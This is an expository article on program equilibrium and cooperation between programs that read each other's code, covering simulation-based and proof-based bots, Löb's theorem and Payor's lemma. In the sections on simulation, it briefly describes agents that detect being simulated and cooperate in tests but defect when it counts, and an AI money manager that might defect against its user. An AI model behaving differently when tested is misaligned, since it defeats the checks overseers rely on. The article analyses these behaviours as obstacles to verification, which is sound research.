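CliqueBot defects against any program that differs from it by even a space or a comment. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld gives the example of two players who write the same rule in a different order. One program cooperates if the texts are the same and otherwise defects, while the other defects if the texts are different and otherwise cooperates, so they defect against each other. Howard foresaw populations of nearly identical programs that cooperate only within their own type, which he called "scarcely unknown in the real world".

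Players who can talk beforehand can agree to submit the same program text. Promises had almost no effect in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but this agreement is self-enforcing because a player who submits a different text gets at most 1 instead of 2. People who write their programs separately are unlikely to produce the same text. A program could ignore differences in spaces and comments, but no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so the program's author would have to anticipate every kind of harmless difference.

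### Cooperation from similar reasoning

Two players might also reason alike without being able to inspect each other. In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter revived Rapoport's argument that such players should cooperate, and called players who rely on it *superrational*. But when he held a tournament, most players defected.

Philosophers disagree about the argument because it depends on what makes a choice rational. According to *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose the act with the best expected results, treating the act as evidence about everything else. Suppose a player thinks its partner will make the same choice with probability *m*. The player's expected payoff is 2*m* if it cooperates and 3 − 2*m* if it defects, since defecting yields 1 with probability *m* and 3 otherwise. Cooperating is therefore better if *m* is greater than 3/4.

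*Causal decision theory* evaluates an act only by its effects, so it supports the standard reply to Rapoport and recommends defecting whatever the value of *m*. Howard compares the argument for cooperating to A. J. Ayer's example of a Calvinist who abstains from sin in order to have been saved.

Players who submit CliqueBot don't have to settle this dispute. If the partner has submitted CliqueBot, submitting the same text causes the partner's program to cooperate, because that program reads the player's text before it moves. Both theories therefore recommend CliqueBot to a player who is confident that the partner will submit it.

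### Running the other player's program

A program can run its opponent's program and copy its move, which lets it respond to what the opponent does, however the opponent's text is written. If only one player has such a program and the other player knows it, the other player does best to cooperate, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If both players have one, the programs again simulate each other in an endless loop. Duclaux and colleagues mostly study programs that search for proofs instead, partly because of this problem.

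Howard considered letting programs run on computers of different speeds. A program on a fast computer could finish simulating a slower opponent and then copy its move. More generally, a program could simulate its opponent for a fixed number of steps, copy the opponent's move if the simulation finishes, and otherwise defect. Another program with a higher limit could predict any program of this kind, so none could predict all the others.

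This does not help two programs with the same limit. Each would have to finish simulating the other before it could finish itself, so both run out of steps and defect.

Limiting the depth of nested simulations would require each simulated program to receive its current depth as an input, but a program in this game receives only its opponent's text. A program that could detect that it was being simulated could also cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

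### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves the problem with a program called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating the opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the opponent's move.

Suppose both players submit this program. Each simulated program has the same chance ε of cooperating immediately, so one of them eventually does, and the chain stops. The program simulating it copies that cooperation, as does the next, and so on up to the real program. Both players therefore cooperate every time, and neither program has to track how deep the chain is.

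The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 1/ε runs including the real program's own. A smaller ε therefore means a longer running time, but a larger one lets defectors exploit the program more often. Against a program that always defects, the grounded program cooperates with probability ε, so the defector's expected payoff is 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε and the grounded program's is 1 − ε.

| ε | Simulations on average | Constant defector's payoff | Grounded program's payoff against it |
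|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

A player facing the grounded program can get 2 by cooperating, so always defecting does not pay as long as 1 + 2ε is at most 2, which means that ε is at most 1/2. Defecting only some of the time does not pay either. If a program cooperates with probability *x*, the grounded program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*x*. The player who submitted the first program therefore expects

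1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*x*.

If ε is below 1/2, this rises with *x* and reaches 2 when *x* is 1, so two grounded programs are in equilibrium. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs, and is 2/3 for the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 in Oesterheld's 2022 note.

The grounded program resembles *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. The simulations take the place of earlier rounds. Oesterheld shows that other strategies for repeated two-player games can be turned into programs in the same way without becoming easier to exploit. But the method works only for strategies that depend solely on the opponent's last move. It cannot reproduce "win-stay, lose-switch", for instance, because that strategy also depends on the player's own last move.

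Unlike CliqueBot, the grounded program doesn't depend on the exact text of the opponent's program. It can also cooperate with other kinds of programs, such as FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will. Whoever writes the grounded program doesn't have to understand the opponent's program, which could be a large neural network, as long as the grounded program can run it.

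The grounded program also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, so it scores 2 against them, while Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would score 3. Oesterheld told Filan that this may be wise if the opponent's author has thought strategically. An author might pick at random from a series of programs. The simplest always cooperates, the next cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the simplest, and so on. A program that exploited the simplest would then lose the cooperation of the next. This reason to cooperate does not apply if the opponent is just an object that nobody designed to respond to others.

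Long chains of simulation can also be wasteful. In the same conversation, Oesterheld suggests that software could recognise two grounded programs and work out the result without running the whole chain. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) reduces players' payoffs according to how much computing time they use.

### Three or more players

With three players, a grounded program has to simulate two others unless it cooperates at once, which it does with probability ε. Each run therefore starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If ε is below 1/2, this average exceeds one, and the runs can multiply for ever. When ε is 0.1, the chance that they ever stop is 1 in 9.

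A program could avoid this by simulating one opponent chosen at random, but it might punish the wrong player. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If player 2 defects, she gets 11 if nobody punishes her, 8 if only player 1 or only player 3 does, and 5 if both do. So defection is unprofitable only if both punish her.

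Player 3 punishes player 2 by defecting. If player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees a defection, he needs to know who defected first to tell whether player 3 is the culprit or is punishing player 2.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, then simulates that many earlier rounds. If ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.6, 0.4, 0.8, 0.03, three numbers come before 0.03, so each program simulates three earlier rounds.

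For the first round, the program runs everyone's program, including its own, on a sequence that starts at 0.03. None of them finds any earlier rounds, so they all move immediately. For the second round, it runs them on a sequence that starts at 0.8, so they respond to the first round. For the third, the sequence starts at 0.4. The program then makes its real move in response to all three rounds, which show who defected first.

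The simulations always stop because each starts later in the sequence than the one that launched it. Many of them are duplicates, and for small ε the average running time is infinite unless the programs store each result and reuse it.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for players with shared randomness. It covers any payoffs the players could achieve by coordinating their random choices, provided that each player gets strictly more than its minimax payoff. Player 1 and the two potential defectors can therefore all cooperate and get 6 each.

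If each program has only its own random numbers, the players may fail to coordinate a punishment. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector.

Suppose one pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two programs simulate it with different random numbers, so each independently sees a defection 3/4 of the time. If each hires a lawyer when it sees a defection, both do so only 9/16 of the time. The defector then expects 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. Cooper and colleagues show that no other punishment available to these programs would deter him. With shared randomness, both would see the same simulated defection and could hire lawyers together.

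This difficulty does not arise when each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's move, because private randomness is then enough. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 is an example, since cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. But no program that relies on simulation can achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem without shared randomness.

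### When simulation has a cost

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other and has to pay to do so. In its main example, Alice is considering letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If she does and Bobble cooperates, each gains $25,000. If Bobble defects, it takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without any way to check whether Bobble will cooperate, Alice keeps her money and neither side gains anything.

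Suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the system and find out what it will do. She cannot check every time in equilibrium, because Bobble would then always cooperate and checking would waste money. But if she never checked, Bobble would defect. In one equilibrium, Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time, while Alice checks with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. In another, which still exists, Bobble usually defects and Alice keeps her money without checking.

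In the cooperative equilibrium, Alice would not check more often if checking were cheaper. If a check cost $1,000, she would still check 5/6 of the time, because that rate makes Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Bobble would defect only 1 per cent of the time, and Alice's average gain would rise to $23,750. If a check cost more than $20,000, this equilibrium would not exist.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who might be simulated, simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided it reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. In the stag hunt, rewarding the simulator for using simulation would eliminate the equilibrium in which both hunt hare. The same reward would not lead to cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because their simulator always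 chooses its best response and defecting is best whatever the partner does. Oesterheld's grounded program can sustain cooperation in that game only because its author has committed it to copying the partner's move.

Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Suppose two people could start a profitable business, and one of them would then protect her share of the money with a password. If her partner could simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money. She foresees this, so she refuses to start the business.

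In all these cases, the simulation has to match the agent that will really act. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party might supply false source code or change it afterwards, and may not want to reveal private information or trade secrets. An agent that can tell a simulation from reality can also cooperate when tested and defect when the outcome counts.

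## Proving that the other player will cooperate

A program can sometimes determine what another program will do without running it. If the opponent's code ignores its input and always returns "cooperate", a short proof shows that it will cooperate with everyone. Unlike CliqueBot, a program that searches for such proofs does not need its opponent's code to be identical to its own, and it does not start a chain of simulations. But if both players submit such programs, each has to prove something about a program that is trying to prove something about it, so the circularity seems to return.

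### Proofs that a program can search for

In a *formal system*, a proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A computer can check a proof line by line. It can also search for a proof of a given statement by checking every possible string of symbols, shortest first. If a proof exists, the search will find it.

Most of the work on this subject uses *Peano Arithmetic*, or PA, a set of axioms about whole numbers, addition and multiplication. PA can express facts about programs and proofs because both are strings of symbols, and a number can encode any string. So for any statement φ in its language, PA can express the statement that φ has a proof in PA, which logicians write as □φ. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) stresses the difference between □φ, a sentence that can appear inside PA's proofs, and the claim, made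 from outside PA, that PA proves φ.

The argument for cooperation needs three facts about □, where → means "if … then":

1. If PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, because checking a proof is a calculation that PA can carry out.
2. PA proves that if φ → ψ and φ both have proofs, then ψ has one too.
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact stated inside PA.

### FairBot against itself

*FairBot* cooperates if there is a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The idea comes from an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, and Barasz and colleagues developed it into a general theory. Their FairBot has no time limit, so an ordinary program version would search forever if no proof existed. They avoid this by treating FairBot as a formula of arithmetic, which is either true (it cooperates) or false (it defects).

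Against an unconditional cooperator, FairBot finds a short proof and cooperates. Against an unconditional defector there is no proof to find, so it defects. The hard case is a second FairBot. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second one does. With ↔ for "if and only if", their code guarantees that

A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

If both statements have proofs, each program finds the proof it is searching for and cooperates. But mutual defection seems equally consistent. If neither statement has a proof, both searches fail and both programs defect, which would explain why nobody could prove that they cooperate.

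Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do if they could search through extremely long proofs. He reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that all of them either predicted defection at first or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, such as that the programs would cooperate because it was better for them. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell report putting the question to about 100 computer science students and academics, of whom around 95 per cent predicted defection. Respondents usually reasoned that a proof of cooperation would have to be a proof about a proof about a proof, and so on without end.

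### Löb's theorem

The prediction is wrong because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Löb's theorem shows that PA, if consistent, cannot prove □φ → φ for every φ, even though a proof is supposed to guarantee truth. Let φ be the statement 0 = 1. If PA proved "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove that conditional, which is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it limits how far a reasoner can verify its own reasoning.

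The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, then φ." In symbols, Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → φ). PA can form such a sentence by much the same trick that lets a program contain its own text. Now suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. Then □Ψ → φ has one too, because the two are equivalent.
2. By the third fact about □, the statement □Ψ also has a proof.
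3. Putting these two proofs together gives a proof of φ. So □Ψ → □φ.
4. Since □φ → φ, it follows that □Ψ → φ.
5. This is equivalent to Ψ, so PA has now proved Ψ.
6. By the first fact about □, PA therefore proves □Ψ.
7. Steps 4 and 6 together give φ.

To apply the theorem to the two FairBots, let φ be the statement "A and B", that both cooperate. If this statement has a proof, then so do A and B individually. The first FairBot cooperates because B has a proof, and the second because A does, so "A and B" is true. This reasoning relies only on the programs' code, so PA can formalize it and prove □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A and B", so both programs' searches succeed and both cooperate.

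Mutual defection is therefore impossible. It is consistent with the two rules alone, but it requires "A and B" to have no proof, and by Löb's theorem a proof exists. The FairBots will find it by searching through every possible proof, so they do not need to be given the theorem.

### Why this is not wishful thinking

Two agents that copy each other are like the sentence "This sentence is true", because nothing determines whether it is true. Two FairBots are instead like the sentence "This sentence has a proof", which is true by Löb's theorem. Call this sentence H, so that H ↔ □H. PA can prove □H → H directly from this definition, so the theorem implies that PA also proves H. Löb was answering a question that the logician Leon Henkin had asked about this sentence.

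Self-reference can also produce nonsense. Anyone who accepts the sentence "If this sentence is true, then pigs can fly" as meaningful can use it to prove that pigs can fly. The sentence Ψ is similar but refers to proof instead of truth, so the argument gets only as far as step 3, which shows that φ has a proof if Ψ does. The argument can continue only if PA can prove that φ is true if it has a proof. PA can prove this when φ is "both FairBots cooperate", because FairBots act on proofs, but not when φ is "pigs can fly".

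The same argument cannot establish mutual defection. Suppose PA had a proof that both FairBots defect. They would defect only if PA had no proof that they cooperate. The first proof rules out the second only if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

The outcome depends on which action needs a proof, regardless of which is better for the players. Critch and colleagues show this with *CupodBot* ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), a program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. When two CupodBots meet, a proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Both find it and defect, although their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's.

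Barasz and colleagues also give a mechanical method for working out such matches, and two of them turned it into a computer program. The method goes row by row, counting □φ as true if φ is true in every earlier row. The first row has no earlier rows, so every □φ is true there. A player's actual move is the one it eventually settles on as the rows continue.

| Row | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against an unconditional defector | CupodBot against CupodBot |
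|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both cooperate | FairBot cooperates | Both defect |
| 2 | Both cooperate | FairBot defects | Both defect |
| 3 and later | Both cooperate | FairBot defects | Both defect |

In the first row, FairBot cooperates even with a defector, because there is no earlier row in which the defector has defected. From the second row on there is such a row, so FairBot defects. Two FairBots both cooperate in the first row, so they also cooperate in every later row.

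### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, everything it proves is true, so the opponent does cooperate and FairBot is unexploitable. Two FairBots are therefore in program equilibrium, because a player who switches to a program that defects gets 1 instead of 2, and no program that cooperates can get more than 2.

A consistent system can still prove that the opponent will cooperate when it will actually defect. Suppose that a FairBot uses PA with the extra axiom that PA is *in*consistent. This system is consistent if PA is, because PA cannot refute the extra axiom. Suppose also that the opponent cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1. The opponent will defect, but the FairBot's system proves that the opponent will cooperate, so the FairBot cooperates and gets 0.

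Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages or different formal systems. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is sufficient that the systems share a core strong enough for Löb's argument. A FairBot with the false axiom above would cooperate with one whose system assumes that PA is consistent, although the two systems contradict each other.

Critch argues that no program can get a payoff of 3 against FairBot by defecting at the last moment. Suppose that two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time. Once one of them has found its proof, printing "defect" would not change the other's move, so it might seem to bring that payoff. But a program that printed "defect" here would not be FairBot, and its opponent would have found no proof that it cooperates.

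### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, so it scores 2 against them when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues designed *PrudentBot* to get the extra point. It cooperates only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. The second check needs this axiom because it often has to show that another program's search fails. For example, FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because PA has no proof that the defector cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that the defector cooperates. PrudentBot therefore has to assume that PA is consistent to show that FairBot defects, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. If both checks used PA, PrudentBot could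 not cooperate even with a copy of itself.

When two PrudentBots meet, each passes the other's second check, because PA+1 can prove that PrudentBot defects against a defector. Only the first check remains, and Löb's theorem settles it as it did for two FairBots. With the payoffs used here, the two programs score as follows:

| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
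|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

These are the scores of Danielson's approximate constrained maximizer and his reciprocal cooperator. Philipps needed an extra instruction to make two reciprocal cooperators cooperate, but two PrudentBots cooperate without one.

PrudentBot needs its imaginary third player. Suppose a program based its decision only on what PA proves about how its opponent treats it. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot finds that proof and cooperates, and PA can prove this too. The program then cannot distinguish FairBot from an unconditional cooperator, so it must treat the two alike.

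Gauthier's moral objection to Danielson's agent would apply to PrudentBot too. Barasz and colleagues think objections of this kind come from imagining every player as a person. In their example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect others, and is formally in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody thinks this obliges the patient to spread it. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict and respond to what its host would do.

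No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, somebody could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues also describe *TrollBot*, which cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with an unconditional defector. FairBot and PrudentBot fail that test because they both defect against an unconditional defector.

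### Proofs of limited length

A program that has to make a move can't search for a proof forever, so Critch limits FairBot to proofs of at most *k* characters. If it finds no proof within that limit, it defects. Critch and colleagues call this version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it *DupocBot*.

The limit on proof length matters even against simple opponents. A CupodBot with a limit of ten characters cooperates with an unconditional defector, because ten characters are too few to prove that the opponent will defect. With a limit of a billion, it finds the proof and defects.

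It is less obvious that two DupocBots cooperate, because the proof that they cooperate has to fit within the limit too. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem that covers this case. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most *k* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two DupocBots with limit *k* cooperate". In its simplest form, the theorem is:

If the system proves that □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for every *k*, then it also proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

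One general proof covers every limit above the threshold. To apply it to a particular limit, one only has to add a few lines and write out the number. A limit of a trillion characters takes 13 digits to write, and a limit of a trillion trillion takes 25. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit and eventually fits well inside it. There is no endless series of proofs about proofs, because the proof refers to itself and so deals with all the levels at once.

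The theorem also covers programs that differ from each other. Critch requires only that each program cooperate whenever it finds a proof, within its limit, that its opponent will cooperate. The limit must include extra room that grows with the length of the opponent's text. Any two such programs cooperate if both limits are high enough, even if one is much higher than the other.

The players' moves can also be partly random. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least *q*. If the limits are high enough, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 0.9 when *q* is 0.95.

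DupocBot cooperates only if it can verify that its opponent will cooperate. It defects against an opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse within the limit, even if that opponent would have cooperated. Players therefore have a reason to write programs that are clear as well as cooperative.

The time needed to search is a more serious difficulty. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are more strings of 300 characters than atoms in the observable universe. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search, so a program could try likely proofs first. If the right proof came first, the program would cooperate in a fraction of a second. It would be just as safe, because it would still check the proof before relying on it. However, somebody would have to find the proof beforehand, and its details depend on how both programs work.

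It is also unclear how high the limit must be. Critch's theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but does not give its value. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with two specific programs in a weak formal system, then finding the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperated, but they could not prove it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program gives the other. But the swap leaves the proof system unchanged, and that system might not be symmetric between the two words, so a proof about cooperation could be shorter than the matching proof about defection.

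In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture by constructing a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. An axiom states that one action is numbered 0 and the other 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the actions throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. These statements mirror each other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which cannot happen because DupocBot is unexploitable. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This holds for any limit that both programs share.

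For high enough limits, the scores are now these:

| | Against DupocBot | Against CupodBot | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| CupodBot | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

CupodBot never exploits another player, but this doesn't improve its score. DupocBot scores at least as well against each of these opponents and better against two of them.

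Duclaux and colleagues wrote the whole theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, while the authors designed the definitions and the statements to prove. About 96,000 of those lines are used to show that the system can verify its own proofs with proofs that aren't too much longer. Critch and colleagues had assumed that verifying a proof would take a proof of roughly proportional length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a much looser limit on that length, which is still enough for two DupocBots to cooperate.

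They also found a mistake in the earlier work by Critch and colleagues, who believed that a program called DIMCID would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. For high enough limits, DIMCID defects against everyone. It is written to defect if it can prove that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove this statement and make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

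### When a failed search is hard to prove

Duclaux and colleagues studied twelve programs, which gives 78 pairings including each program against itself. They settled 69 of these, and the outcome of the other nine depends on whether a program can prove, within its limit, that another program's search will fail.

One example is DupocBot against CupodTrollBot, which defects only if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. When CupodTrollBot plays DupocBot, it finds no such proof, so it cooperates. DupocBot would cooperate too if it could prove that CupodTrollBot will. To do that, it needs a proof of at most *k* characters that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same limit, finds nothing. The obvious proof is far too long because it would go through every string of up to *k* characters.

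Sometimes there is no short proof of what a program will do. Consider a program that searches, up to some length limit, for a proof that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, the search must fail, because finding such a proof would make the program cooperate, and the proof would be wrong. The program therefore defects. Any proof that the search fails and the program therefore defects must be longer than the limit, because the search would have found one within it.

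Nobody knows how much longer such proofs have to be in general. Duclaux and colleagues connect the nine pairings to an open question in logic: whether a system can prove, in about *n* characters, that it has no contradiction of up to *n* characters. If DupocBot's proof about CupodTrollBot fits within the limit, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects and gets 3 while CupodTrollBot gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues use the second outcome in their main analysis but label it a convention.

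PrudentBot has the same difficulty, because its second check concerns failed proof searches. Barasz and colleagues could use a stronger proof system for this check, but when proof length is limited, the check must allow longer proofs. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a PrudentBot with the same limit for both checks. If there are short proofs that the searches fail, it cooperates with its copy and with DupocBot. Otherwise, it defects against both, and they defect too. A higher limit for the second check might prevent this mutual defection, so the result does not rule out every practical version of PrudentBot.

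### Programs built in different ways

Two players might each choose a robust but different method of cooperating. Oesterheld asked what happens when a program that searches for proofs meets the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the resulting move.

The argument is short if proofs can have any length. If PA proves that the grounded program cooperates, the proof-based FairBot cooperates. If the proof-based FairBot cooperates, the grounded program does too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move. So the grounded program cooperates if PA proves that it does. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove this, so both programs cooperate.

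Another of Critch and colleagues' programs, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against the grounded program, it can prove this directly from the opponent's code, without Löb's theorem, because the grounded program either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC's move.

The grounded program cooperates with probability ε even with an unconditional defector, so it fails PrudentBot's second check. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the check to require only that the opponent defects against a defector with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. For example, if ε is 1 per cent, θ can be no higher than 99 per cent.

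With this change, any two of these four programs cooperate and are in equilibrium, as long as ε is not too large. Players can therefore choose different methods without agreeing on one beforehand, which CliqueBot does not allow. Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length but notes that they matter more for PrudentBot than for the others, and the results of Duclaux and colleagues support this.

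### Does the proof give the player a reason?

Many readers find the argument hard to accept even when they follow each step. *Intuitive cooperation* describes "some mysterious thing" in which someone invokes Löb's theorem and the agents "magically cooperate". Critch and colleagues concede that their explanation may be unsatisfying because it is hard to relate the sentence Ψ to anything the agents care about. Some researchers prefer simulation for this reason, and Levine reports that its supporters consider it "less mind-bending".

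This is a fair complaint about the explanation, but it matters less for the programs. DupocBot only has to find and check a proof, not understand why one exists. A person or an organisation would need reasoning that they could follow and that would also convince the other side.

Critch and colleagues suggest that there might be a more natural proof that refers to itself as a whole. Let C be the statement that both agents cooperate. The proof would go roughly like this: "This is a proof of C. So C has a proof. If C has a proof, then C is true. So C is true." They conjecture that logicians could make this rigorous. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* offers five other approaches, though its author later suspected that they were closer to Löb's theorem than they had seemed. Another approach uses Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem with a simpler proof.

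Critch and colleagues also imagine two institutions using the self-referring argument. Each has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, and has inspected the other's rules, culture and staff. They then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate, which is meant to give each institution the knowledge its policy requires. The document contains no penalties and creates no new obligations.

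The document's first line asserts what the rest is supposed to establish. A reader who doubts that line has no proof to check, whereas DupocBot does. The document would also be useless if either institution had misdescribed its policy. In *Löbian emotional processing of emergent cooperation*, Critch accepts that Löb's theorem is not a theorem about people. Even when its conditions seem to hold for them, its conclusion is only sometimes true, although Critch thinks people do sometimes reason in this pattern.

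The comparison with CupodBot also suggests that transparency can undermine cooperation between institutions. Two institutions might be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict that it will defect. If they open their records to each other, each may find grounds to expect defection, and that expectation may be self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that expect to become more transparent to first change their policies so that they cooperate based on evidence that the other side will cooperate, rather than merely on a lack of evidence that it will defect.

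## Checking a whole group at once

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. In February 2023, Critch proposed a different check, based on a lemma by James Payor, that works for a group of any size. Each agent checks whether the group would cooperate if everyone had proof that it would. Agents that use this check also cooperate, and the proof that they do is shorter than the one that uses Löb's theorem.

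### The condition for joining

Let A, B and C be the statements that three agents cooperate, and let E be the statement that all three do. The agents may use different proof systems, as long as each system includes PA. In this setting, □E means that all three systems prove E. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023), each agent cooperates if its own system proves

□E → E.

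Critch calls a group *trustworthy* if the whole group does cooperate whenever everyone can prove that it cooperates. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) points out that a group might not be trustworthy, because a program that checks proofs can have bugs and a group of people can misunderstand itself.

This condition looks easier to meet than FairBot's. An agent only has to prove that the others would cooperate if there were a proof that everyone cooperates, rather than prove outright that they will.

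### Payor's lemma

The lemma holds for any statement *x*:

If PA proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then PA proves *x*.

The proof uses only the first two of the three facts about □ needed to prove Löb's theorem, *necessitation* (if PA proves *x*, it proves □*x*) and *distributivity* (if *x* → *y* and *x* have proofs, so does *y*). In the table, *x* stands for "everyone in the group cooperates", and the third column follows Critch's reading of each line.

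| Line | Statement | In words | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* → (□*x* → *x*) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy | Tautology |
| 2 | □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*) | If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy | Necessitation and distributivity, from line 1 |
| 3 | □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* | If the group is provably trustworthy, it cooperates | Assumption |
| 4 | □*x* → *x* | The group is trustworthy | Lines 2 and 3 joined together |
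| 5 | □(□*x* → *x*) | The group is provably trustworthy | Necessitation, from line 4 |
| 6 | *x* | The group cooperates | Modus ponens, from lines 3 and 5 |

Modus ponens is the rule that takes us from "if *p*, then *q*" and *p* to *q*.

To apply the lemma to the three agents, we only need line 3. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □E → E, so if all three systems prove it, all three agents cooperate. PA can verify this from the agents' code, so it proves □(□E → E) → E. By the lemma, PA also proves E. Each agent searches for a proof of line 4, and the first four lines are the proof it finds.

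A larger group needs no extra steps, because every member checks the same statement. Three agents could instead each look for a proof that the other two cooperate. They would still all cooperate, but the proof is longer and more nested, with A reasoning about B's reasoning about C's reasoning.

### How much simpler the proof is

Critch counts about six lines for this proof and about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem, though the ratio depends on how much one puts on a line. More importantly, Payor's proof does not need the self-referring sentence Ψ or the third fact about □ (□φ → □□φ). The remaining self-reference is in the agents' code, since each agent's rule mentions E, which includes that agent's own cooperation.

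In a comment on Critch's post, Sam Eisenstat gave another proof, which uses *possible worlds*. Some worlds are visible from others, and □E is true in a world if E is true in every world visible from it. Suppose the lemma's assumption holds in every world, but somebody defects in world 1. Then □(□E → E) must be false there, since otherwise everyone would cooperate. So □E → E is false in some world visible from world 1, which we can call world 2. This means □E is true in world 2, but somebody defects there.

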